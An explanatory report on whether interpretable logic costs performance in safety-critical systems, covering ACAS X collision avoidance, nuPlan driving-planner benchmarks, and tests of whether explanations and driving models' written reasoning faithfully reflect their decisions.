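Engineers plot slices of the table to see what it does. Kochenderfer and colleagues show one for a simplified model in which both aircraft are flying level. The plot has a notch where the two are at almost the same altitude. There, the best action is to wait before issuing an alert, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up above the other. The notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the older logic had no such delay. Once they saw it, they could explain it with the same reasoning as for the tractor's second look.

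### How the two systems compared

The developers ran both systems through the same simulated encounters. They estimated collision risk with a statistical model of US airspace built from radar recordings. To measure unnecessary alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS. The table gives the change from TCAS to ACAS X. It shows two figures where Holland and colleagues report different values in different places.

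| Measure | Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | Holland and colleagues, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of near mid-air collision | −47% | −59% |
| All alerts | −40% | −50% or −59% |
| Alerts with a planned 500-foot separation | −56% | −67% |
| Reversed advisories | not given | −65% or −68% |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | not given | −53% |
| Strengthened advisories | not given | +6% |

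The 2012 paper also reports that safety improved by 54%, but its own numbers do not support this. TCAS left 8.96% of the original risk and ACAS X left 4.8%. The second figure is 54% of the first, so the reduction is about 46%. In the 2013 paper, TCAS left only 3.6% of the risk and ACAS X left 1.48%. Because the TCAS baselines are so different, the change from 47% to 59% isn't a clean measure of progress between the two versions.

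Everyone who produced these figures was working on ACAS X. The replayed encounters also favour ACAS X on unnecessary alerts, because they include only cases in which TCAS had alerted and leave out any in which only ACAS X would alert. The collision figures do not have this problem. Both systems received the same kind of surveillance data in the 2013 tests, so better sensors cannot explain the improvement.

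These results are evidence against hand-written logic as people have managed to write it, for a problem with much uncertainty and fairly few relevant quantities. Experts had been refining the TCAS rules for decades without finding the notch, and each revision was slow. The results do not prove that hand-written rules could never do as well, since somebody could now copy the notch into TCAS as another rule.

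In 2012, ACAS X did worse than TCAS in one important category, issuing 38% more advisories to aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways. The developers knew this was because they had not included such approaches in the model, and they later made a separate table for these operations in a variant named ACAS Xo.

### How pilots and regulators shaped the table

Pilots would not have accepted the safest table. Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months on nine versions, changing the costs each time simulations showed behaviour that pilots or controllers would find disruptive or confusing. The first version produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

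The team responded by raising the penalty for a reversal and making the penalty for any further reversal infinite. An infinite penalty works as an absolute rule, since no reduction in collision risk can outweigh it. The early versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more orders to climb or descend, so the team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. ACAS X therefore tends to start with a gentle advisory and strengthen it if necessary, which accounts for the 6% increase in the table.

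Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the unions of pilots and controllers took part through the committees that write the technical standards. According to Katz and colleagues, the standard for TCAS sets out its logic in pseudocode, and the one for ACAS X uses the programming language Julia. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary US operations then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes.

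The FAA requires the same software assurance level for ACAS Xa, which uses a calculated table, as for TCAS II. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the agency, Maggard (2023) classes a missing or incorrect advisory as hazardous. Where a fault could cause one without the crew knowing, the software must meet level B of DO-178C. Because pilots can also look out of the window and controllers can intervene, the FAA tolerates a higher probability of failure than usual, but it does not lower the severity class.

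### Approval in 2025 and 2026

ACAS Xa is the variant that is to replace TCAS II on large aircraft. The US standards body RTCA accepted it as the next standard in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), and the FAA's order setting out how manufacturers can get approval took effect in February 2020. But Maggard reported that, by September 2023, no manufacturer had applied for certification under that order. The FAA had stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II in March 2022.

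Europe did not permit ACAS Xa at that time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed allowing it. Aviacionline's *Nuevos sistemas ACAS Xa aprobados para el espacio aéreo europeo* reports that the EU has since changed its rules to let larger aircraft carry either system.

In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS worked as intended in the accident. After its investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS (NTSB, 2026). It also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give alerts at lower altitudes.

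Congress had not made ACAS X compulsory by early December 2026. *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (House Armed Services Committee, 2026), a summary of a House bill, set out steps towards a mandate and described certification of ACAS Xa as still to come. On 7 December, negotiators from both chambers announced a compromise that would have the FAA draw up a plan for advancing ACAS X, but both chambers still had to vote on it (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

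Of the other variants, ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, has a published standard, *ED-275 Vol. I*, from the European standards body EUROCAE. The standard for ACAS Xr, for helicopters, was still a draft in March 2026, when EUROCAE opened it for comment (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026). The NTSB wants ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest US airports once the standard is final.

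Committees accepted the logic years before manufacturers sought to certify products that use it. None of these sources attributes the slow adoption to the table being hard to read.

### Whether the table counts as interpretable

Pilots get no less explanation from ACAS Xa than they did from TCAS II. Aerospace America reports that ACAS Xa runs on the same components and gives crews the same kinds of alert. Neither system displays a reason for an instruction to climb. However, engineers and investigators have a harder time finding out why ACAS Xa chose one advisory over another.

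Suppose the table has a cost of 2 for descending and 5 for climbing (the numbers are invented). The system chose to descend because the cost was lower, but the entries do not show where the 2 and the 5 came from. Each entry is a sum of expected costs, so engineers can go back to the model and calculate the parts separately. They might find that an advisory costs 1 in either direction, and that the chance of a collision, which costs 1,000, is 0.1% after a descent and 0.4% after a climb. That explanation is faithful, because those quantities determined the choice. It is less informative than a TCAS projection that a descent will leave 400 feet between the aircraft, since it doesn't identify what would go wrong in the climb.

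Being able to follow one ACAS X advisory through the table with a calculator is weak evidence that the table is interpretable, because a patient engineer could do the same with a small neural network. But unlike a single weight in a neural network, every number in the table has a known meaning: the expected cost of one action in one state, according to a model that people wrote down. The developers' experience with parallel runways suggests that this is useful in practice, since they could trace the extra alerts to a gap in the model. However, it was simulation that revealed the ten reversals in 21 seconds, which nobody had predicted by reading the list of costs.

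The design of ACAS X is therefore interpretable, but the individual entries in its lookup table are not. It is easier to read than TCAS in one respect, because a short list of penalties sets the balance between collisions and needless alerts, while in TCAS that balance is spread across hundreds of lines of rules. A regulator who required only a readable model and readable penalties could approve ACAS X, but one who required a readable reason for every advisory would have to keep TCAS and, on the developers' estimates, accept roughly twice the risk of a near mid-air collision.

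The ACAS X table can be checked because its designers stated the problem in full and a computer solved it. An MIT bulletin, *ACAS X Provides Next-Generation Collision Avoidance* (2023), describes the system as using machine learning, which obscures this reason. Engineers cannot state the problem of recognising a person in full.

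## Whether interpretable logic costs performance in learned systems

ACAS X outperformed hand-written rules without using a neural network. Most driverless vehicles do use neural networks, and engineers have long assumed that such systems would perform worse if their logic were readable. If a readable planner can drive as well as an opaque one, a regulator can require the readable one without causing extra collisions.

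### The claim of a trade-off

Nusser (2009), in a thesis on machine learning for safety-related uses, gave an early version of the assumption that interpretability reduces performance. Nusser described neural networks and support vector machines as accurate but hard to interpret, and rule systems, decision trees and linear models as easy to interpret but usually less accurate. Nusser still held that safety-related uses need transparent solutions that experts can validate, because nobody could prove that a neural network with high accuracy on the available data would perform well on every possible combination of inputs.

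*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) summarizes the common view and quotes Nusser at length. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He agreed that the most powerful methods tended to be the least transparent, and wrote that safety-critical systems should put reliability before capability. Engineers can inspect a transparent system as well as test it, so they have more ways to find out whether it is reliable.

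That ranking is less helpful for the two tractor planners, because the opaque planner's extra capability is that it has fewer collisions. It is easier to accept when capability means speed or convenience. The claimed trade-off was also a generalisation about families of methods, which Muehlhauser supported with a graph placing a handful of methods by robustness and transparency. An engineer cannot work out from that graph how much accuracy a readable model would lose on a particular task.

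Muehlhauser also doubted that the type of method determines how transparent a system is. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to read than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but with 100,000 of each, it is less clear which is easier. TCAS had the same problem on a smaller scale, since its rules were readable one by one but hard to understand together.

### Rudin's argument against the trade-off

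In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin called the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are structured and meaningful, such as a person's age or number of past offences. In one example, a list of three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use.

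Another premise is that an analyst who can read a model may notice that it relies on a mistake in the data, correct the mistake and train a better model. Interpretability can therefore improve accuracy over the course of a project, even if an opaque model would be more accurate after a single round of training.

Rudin's most general premise is that many different models fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of a model f, L* is the lowest error any candidate achieves and ε is the extra error that engineers will accept, the set contains every model for which

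L(f) ≤ L* + ε

Rudin argues that if this set of accurate models is large, it probably contains at least one that people can read. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 candidate models is in the set and that 50,000 candidates are simple enough to read. If the readable candidates are like a random sample of all candidates, the chance that at least one is in the set is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99%. If only one candidate in a billion is in the set, the chance falls to about 0.005%. The argument therefore depends on how large the set is and on whether readable models are as likely as others to be in it. Neither is guaranteed, and Rudin claims only that an accurate readable model often exists.

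Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. The tractor's maker could still use the opaque planner under this rule, because the readable one has four times as many collisions. The rule is therefore weaker than an absolute requirement for interpretable logic, though for those high-stakes decisions both would rule out an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well.

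### Tables of data and camera images

The premises hold fairly well for data in tables, where each column has a known meaning. A generalised additive model, one of the main interpretable methods, calculates a separate contribution from each column and adds them up:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

An engineer can plot each f as a curve and see, for instance, how the predicted stopping distance changes with the trailer's weight. Some versions add terms for pairs of columns, which an engineer can plot as contour maps. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a model of this family on a large collection of tables. The model ranked in the top third against 29 other methods for predicting quantities and 32 for predicting categories.

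According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees and are also opaque, generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to have interpretable features. The network beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all datasets. It matched boosted trees on two datasets and was slightly behind them on another.

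Some of the accuracy loss returns if "interpretable" means that a person can make sense of the model. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the contour maps in standard additive models can be too irregular for anyone to check against their knowledge of the subject. Koike restricted each map to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms, and slightly less accurate than those with unrestricted pairwise terms, so making the model readable did reduce accuracy a little.

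Camera images are different because a single pixel has no useful meaning. If the worker beside the trailer moves half a metre, thousands of pixel values change, although the scene means the same thing. A short rule about pixel brightness could hardly recognise people, so readable models are much less likely than others to be accurate. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that deep networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, as it usually is with images.

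Rudin redefines what counts as a readable image model. One such network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the beak or wing, with parts of training images, and it can show which ones they resemble. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of opaque networks. Saiwa's *MIT and PoliMi Advance AI's Power to Explain Its Own Decisions* reports that a more recent method, which makes vision models base their predictions on concepts people can understand, improved accuracy on bird species and skin lesions. These results show that making the last step readable need not reduce accuracy much. But an ordinary neural network still turns the pixels into parts or concepts, and classifying a photograph of one bird is much easier than identifying what is in a dark yard in the rain.

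A planner's input is more like a table than an image, with a row for each detected object and columns for its class, position and speed. Rudin's premises should therefore suit planning better than perception. Researchers have also compared readable and learned logic most directly in planning.

### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

The nuPlan benchmark tests planners in simulated traffic built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. Planners receive a detailed map and the true positions of other road users, so the benchmark does not test perception.

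In open-loop testing, the simulator replays a recorded drive whatever the planner does, and the score depends on how closely the planner predicts the human driver's path. In closed-loop testing, the planner controls the car, so a mistake affects what happens next. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive traffic) or respond to the car (reactive traffic).

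Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. They started from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following another car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep. The exponent δ determines how quickly the acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. If a = 1 m/s², v = 5 m/s, v₀ = 10 m/s, δ = 4 and s* = 10 m, the car speeds up at about 0.7 m/s² with a 20-metre gap, slows very slightly with a 10-metre gap and brakes at about 3 m/s² with a 5-metre gap.

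PDM-Closed applies the formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, which gives 15 possible paths. It simulates four seconds of driving along each, assuming that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, and scores the results for rule compliance, progress and comfort. It then takes the path with the highest score, or brakes hard if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds. An engineer can look up all 15 scores and see why the planner chose one path over the others.

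Dauner and colleagues tested it on 1,118 scenarios, a set known as Val14. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
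| PDM-Hybrid | Mostly rule-based | 92 | 93 | 84 |

The learned planners imitated people well but drove badly. PDM-Open, a small network that ignores all other road users, had the best open-loop score of the six, but when it controlled the car, small errors built up until the car left the road. The hybrid planner adds a learned correction only to the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's steering controller does not use that part, so the correction raises the open-loop score without changing how the car drives. An early version of this hybrid came first among 25 teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

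These results refuted the assumption that learned planners were already better, but the test favoured PDM-Closed, whose scoring formula closely resembles the benchmark's own. Like PDM-Closed, the benchmark's reactive traffic uses IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan developers' account of the benchmark, acknowledges that this may give IDM planners an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes.

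### Planner results in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since caught up. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) compare recent planners on Val14 and on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios with hazards such as jaywalkers and crashed cars. Their own planner, also called Mosaic, scores highest.

| Planner | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
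| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.87 | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not given | 93.8 | not given |
| FlowDrive* | Hybrid | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

In 2023, the best learned planner scored about 20 points below PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW, which learned by trial and error among simulated vehicles without any recordings of human driving, now scores slightly above PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive, which learned by imitation, still score below PDM-Closed there. This fits the explanation that imitation gives a planner little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

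A higher score does not always mean better driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compared a planner before and after trial-and-error training. The training raised the planner's score and its progress along the route, but made its sharpest jerks worse.

Mosaic runs the rule-based PDM-Closed and the partly learned FlowDrive* side by side. A shared check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a readable formula picks the better of those that remain. If the check rejects both paths, the car brakes at 8 m/s². On the Val14 benchmark, each planner with its original safety check caused 25 collisions, while Mosaic caused 16 with the shared check and 40 without it.

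Le Large and colleagues also ran each planner alone with the shared check, which is close to a real version of the two-planner example. PDM-Closed caused 17 collisions and scored 92.37, while FlowDrive* caused 15 and scored 93.37. The difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. The fourfold difference in collisions in the tractor example is much larger than the difference between good planners in this test.

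Mosaic can report which path it took and why it rejected the other, but not how FlowDrive* generated its path. FlowDrive*'s path scored higher in 18.6% of time steps and tied in another 52.6%, and Mosaic breaks ties in favor of FlowDrive*. The car therefore follows a path from this opaque planner about 71% of the time. A regulator who wants a reason for each choice between paths could accept this, but not one who also wants to know how the system generated each path.

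The ranking also depends on the simulated traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with a learned model of human driving. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed still led by 90.6 to 88.5. The new traffic model could favour Diffusion Planner because the two use the same type of network, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a learned planner of a different type gained even more on the hard scenarios.

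*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) similarly found that PDM-Closed did best on routine driving, while a planner trained by trial and error did best where vehicles had to negotiate with each other. A hybrid of the two beat both in nearly all settings. Routine driving may leave little for learning to improve. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave PDM-Closed perfect knowledge of where other vehicles would go, and its non-reactive Val14 score rose only from 92.84 to 93.80.

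Small score differences between papers mean little, because the same planner can score very differently from one paper to another. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 52.90 for Diffusion Planner on interPlan, more than twice the 24.71 that Le Large and colleagues report. Averages can also hide weaker results in individual settings. The learned planner in *ExecDiffuser* (2026) averages 85.62 across six nuPlan settings, compared with 84.49 for PDM-Closed, but in reactive Val14 traffic it scores about 87, five points lower than PDM-Closed.

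### Modular, end-to-end and intermediate designs

All the nuPlan planners receive a list of objects, as the planner in a modular vehicle does. The weakness of modular designs is that this list may omit something the planner needs, such as a worker's glance towards the lane. An end-to-end network lacks the readable list but can learn to use such details, because training adjusts all its parts together to improve driving.

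Motional, a driverless-car company that has moved from rule-based to learned planning, says that training its prediction and planning models together lets them adapt to each other and gives the vehicle more foresight. The company is working towards a fully end-to-end system.

UniAD, a research model from 2023, is an intermediate design that trains its stages together but still outputs tracked objects, a road map and predicted movements. However, its planner uses the network's internal features rather than those outputs, so an engineer could see a correct list of objects while the planner responded to something else.

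Researchers at MIT and Motional addressed this problem with a design called CW-Net, which MIT News reported in September 2026. They took a planner already trained to imitate human drivers and replaced its last layer with two new ones. The first recognises concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the second chooses how to drive. Motional says that the second layer acts only on the concepts, so a concept shown on the dashboard is what caused the car to brake, but the explanation may still not be fully faithful.

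The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged. CW-Net drove about as well as the original planner in benchmark tests, and they also ran it on a real car. This is good evidence that readable concepts can be added to an existing planner with almost no loss of performance, though it comes from the method's developers. As with the bird classifiers, nobody can follow how the layers underneath decide that a cyclist is close.

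### Models that write out their reasoning

Some driving models produce a written explanation along with a path. According to NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026), the company's Alpamayo 1.5 takes in video, navigation instructions and the vehicle's recent movements, and produces a written account of the causes of its decisions. NVIDIA presents this as an aid to safety audits, but it has an interest in the model's adoption.

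*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) describes a way to base the text on actual rules. The developers ran several rule-based planners through varied scenarios, kept only complete runs in which the vehicle neither collided nor left the road, and used the planners' recorded steps to train a model to reason and drive. PDM-Closed was the best teacher in most scenarios at junctions and traffic lights. Readable rules help produce good training data for a model like this, even though the finished model is a neural network.

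To measure how written reasoning affects performance, engineers would have to train the same model with and without it, compare the driving, and measure how long the text takes to generate. If generating the text delayed braking by half a second, the tractor's stopping distance would grow from 9.5 to 12 metres. Generating the text after braking would avoid the delay, but the text could then have no influence on the decision.

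### Traffic law as machine-readable rules

Another proposal is to write traffic law in a form that software can apply directly. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) reports that Ignite, part of the car-parts maker Forvia Hella, is working on this with Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells software for logical reasoning. Both companies would gain if regulators required such rules. Ian Horrocks, a co-founder of Oxford Semantic Technologies, says in the opinion article *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (2026) that the main difficulty is proving how the cars think.

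A simple rule might be

person(x) and on_crossing(x) and approaching(vehicle, x) → must_stop(vehicle)

If the vehicle stopped, the software could show the rule and the facts that triggered it. An investigator could check both without understanding a neural network, although the fact "person(x)" would still come from a learned detector.

Such rules would reduce performance if they were too rigid. For example, a rule against crossing a solid line would leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry unless somebody had encoded an exception. The nearest thing to a measured case is Mosaic's shared collision check, which is readable and raised the planner's reactive score on Val14 from 92.82 to 94.18. However, predicting a collision is a narrower task than applying traffic law, which contains many exceptions and words such as "reasonable".

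### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To measure how interpretable logic affects performance, researchers should compare systems that differ only in their logic and have the same sensors, training or tuning data, operational design domain and computing power. Waymo's and Tesla's cars differ in most of these respects, so researchers could not tell from a difference in their safety whether one design is better.

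Dauner and colleagues gave every planner the same scenarios, map and true object positions. They reported computing times but did not equalise them, and PDM-Closed had an advantage because its scoring formula was modelled on the benchmark's. Mosaic's single-planner tests also used the same safety check for both planners. The comparison between CW-Net and the planner it came from is one of the closest, because the two share most of their network.

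*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) is probably the fairest test of a complete readable planner. Look built 16 planners by combining four textbook ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing the movement along it. Each replaced UniAD's learned planner, while UniAD's perception and the controller that carries out the plan stayed the same. None of the planners had a detailed map. The cars drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera images from real drives, so perception made mistakes. Look tuned the textbook planners on other data and did not retune them for this test.

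Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's and seven lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, against UniAD's 32.0. Picking the best of 16 after the test somewhat exaggerates the gain, but 9.7 points is about seven times the standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The true uncertainty is greater than the standard error suggests, because the scenarios share a limited number of street scenes. The best planner also started more slowly than UniAD's, but it gained most in scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds, so caution alone does not explain the result.

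The gain was largest with stationary or oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. There was no gain against cars that deliberately steered at the vehicle, because the textbook planner relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not include the turn.

Look's main limitation is that it tested only one end-to-end model, which is several years old. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, but its perception also differs, so the score does not show whether its planner is better than the textbook one. Computing power was also unequal, because the textbook planners ran in addition to all of UniAD. The best textbook planner finds its path by numerical optimisation, so, as with ACAS X, people can read its goals and penalties but not the logic of each choice.

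None of these driving tests replaced the learned detector with readable logic. In Look's test, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of them using the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault in those runs. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test could not show whether perception or planning was at fault. On this evidence, requiring readable logic only for the planner would probably reduce performance slightly in routine driving and somewhat more where vehicles have to negotiate with each other. Extending the requirement to perception could reduce performance far more, because no readable detector has yet matched a neural network at finding people in camera images.

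## Who needs an explanation and when it can be trusted

As long as driverless vehicles depend on learned detectors, an explanation of what a vehicle did will eventually involve a component that nobody can interpret. How much this matters depends on who wants the explanation and what they plan to use it for.

Suppose the shape at the corner of the trailer was a worker (both the incident and the tractor are invented). At 20 metres, the detector gave a probability of 0.65 that the shape was a person. The probability then fell to 0.2, and the planner did not slow the tractor. When the tractor was 7 metres away, the worker stepped into the lane. The emergency brake reacted at once, but the tractor needs 7.5 metres to stop, so it hit the worker at about 1.6 metres per second and broke the worker's ankle. If the tractor had braked a fifth of a second earlier, it would have stopped half a metre short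 of the worker.

### Five questions about one braking decision

| Who asks | Purpose | Question about the braking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finding faults | What in the images made the probability fall, and where else would that happen? |
| Assessor | Approval | Does the detector recognise workers throughout the operational design domain? |
| Remote operator | Acting in time | Why has the tractor stopped, and may it move again? |
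| Accident investigator | Preventing a repeat | What happened in what order, and what would have prevented the injury? |
| Injured worker | Getting compensation | Was the tractor defective or somebody at fault, and did that cause the injury? |

A message on the operator's screen such as "emergency stop: person in path" accurately answers the operator's question in a second. But it doesn't help the developer, because it leaves out the fall in the probability, or the assessor, who has to judge thousands of scenes rather than one. The investigator would find it misleading, because the mistake was failing to slow down earlier. A long technical report might satisfy everyone except the operator, who could not read it while somebody was lying in front of the tractor.

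Ward makes a similar distinction in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety research programme at the University of York. Developers mostly need to understand the model as a whole, while end users need explanations of single decisions. Omeiza and Kunze list eleven kinds of recipient, from pedestrians to insurers, in *Explainability*, guidance on driverless cars. They also report a user study that compared four kinds of explanation: what the car did, why it did it, why it did not do something else, and what it would have done in other circumstances. People who received "why not" explanations did best on the study's tasks in every type of event except near misses. They were also the only group whose comments about trust became more positive. This suggests telling the operator why the tractor did not slow down as well as why it stopped. But trust is only worth raising if the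 explanations are true, and the study's results did not depend on whether they were.

The injured worker's question is legal. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* (Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger) explains that a claim against the producer generally requires a defect that caused the harm, while a claim against the user generally requires a breach of duty that caused it. A court may therefore want to know how often the whole fleet fails, whether the producer trained the system for the place where it worked, and what the operator had been told about when to step in, none of which can be found in the network's weights.

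### How explanations are produced

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. If F(x) is the detector's score for "person" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how much the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Software can calculate this for every pixel and display the results as a heat map. On the tractor, the map might be brightest where a floodlight reflects off the worker's wet coat. The developer then knows which area influenced the score most, but not whether the detector responded to the glare, the colour or the broken outline.

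A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, without the reflection, the probability would have stayed high and the tractor would have slowed. Investigators and courts ask what would have changed the result, but Buiten and colleagues warn that current methods do not satisfactorily separate causes from correlations. The change must also be one that could happen in a yard, because altering a few hundred scattered pixels may reverse a network's output without helping anyone prevent an accident.

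A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the opaque one. With LIME, a well-known method, engineers create many variations of a scene, record the network's output for each and fit a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to variations close to the original. For the tractor, the formula might be

probability of a person ≈ 0.3 + 0.4 × upright − 0.5 × reflection

where each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. An upright shape with a reflection gets 0.2. Without the reflection it gets 0.7, although the network itself gave 0.65. The formula is readable because it leaves out most of what the network does, which is why Rudin rejects such approximations for high-stakes decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can help doctors understand an opaque system and make doctor and system more accurate together. That is a good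 reason to give a surrogate to a developer who can check its suggestions, but a weaker one for giving it to a court as an account of what happened.

Written reasons, such as those Alpamayo produces, are the easiest explanations to read, but the method does not guarantee that the text describes the calculation that steered the vehicle.

A modular vehicle can also report the numbers that passed between its components. If the detector sent the planner "person, 0.2", that output is a faithful explanation of why the planner kept its speed, but it doesn't explain why the detector produced it.

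### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The basic test of an explanation is to change the factor it names and see whether the decision changes. If the heat map highlights the reflection as the cause, the developer can paint it out of the recorded images and run the detector again. If the probability stays at 0.2, that counts against the explanation. A return to 0.65 supports it, although the painted images may differ from real ones in other ways that affect the network.

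Omeiza and Kunze also list a test called data staining. Engineers plant a known clue in the training data, such as a small mark on every picture of a person, so that the network learns to rely on it. An explanation method that fails to point to the mark is unreliable. Because the test uses a network built for the purpose, failing it is stronger evidence against a method than passing it is evidence that the method will be reliable on the tractor.

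In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) applied the basic test to the written reasons of four driving models that produce text before choosing a path: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. They kept the camera images fixed, edited the text and let each model go on to choose a path. Some edits changed the meaning, for example from nudging left to nudging right. Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler.

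Any change of wording can move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras:

effect of an edit = (shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase) / shift with cameras blanked

Each shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about 19% of the 3.28 metres that blanking the cameras moved it. That was the largest effect of any change of meaning across the models. In AutoVLA and ORION, changes of meaning averaged about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler averaged about 16%. These two models needed some text, but its meaning made little difference.

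Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, slightly below chance. The measure may understate Alpamayo's consistency because it uses only the end of the path, and a car that nudges left around a truck may have returned to its lane by then. Still, the paths labelled "left" and "right" by the model ended only 0.01 metres apart at the median.

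AutoVLA's result shows why agreement between words and actions is weak evidence of faithfulness. Its stated direction was nearly always correct, yet changing the text barely changed the path, probably because both came from the same source, such as the navigation instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and turn left without using the sentence to steer. A yard supervisor could see a tractor's messages match its movements for months and still not know why it moved.

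In a further test, the researchers used software to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the missing object, so the written reasons responded to the images. But the new path did not always follow the new text. The researchers give examples of this but no rate, so it is not clear how often it happened.

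An earlier experiment found an even weaker link between a model's written reasoning and the driving it plans. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 samples from the nuPlan recordings, with written reasoning added. When they replaced the decision in a model's reasoning with a contradictory one from another scene, its open-loop planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A model trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92. But when they withheld the car's speed, past movements and navigation goal, the score dropped to 54.56, because the models had mostly learned to continue what the car was already doing.

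These scores cover only three seconds of driving. A car's present speed and heading usually predict its position well over that time, so reasoning can do little to improve the scores. Reasoning would matter more when a worker is about to step into the car's path, which is also when a model that merely continues the car's present motion is most dangerous.

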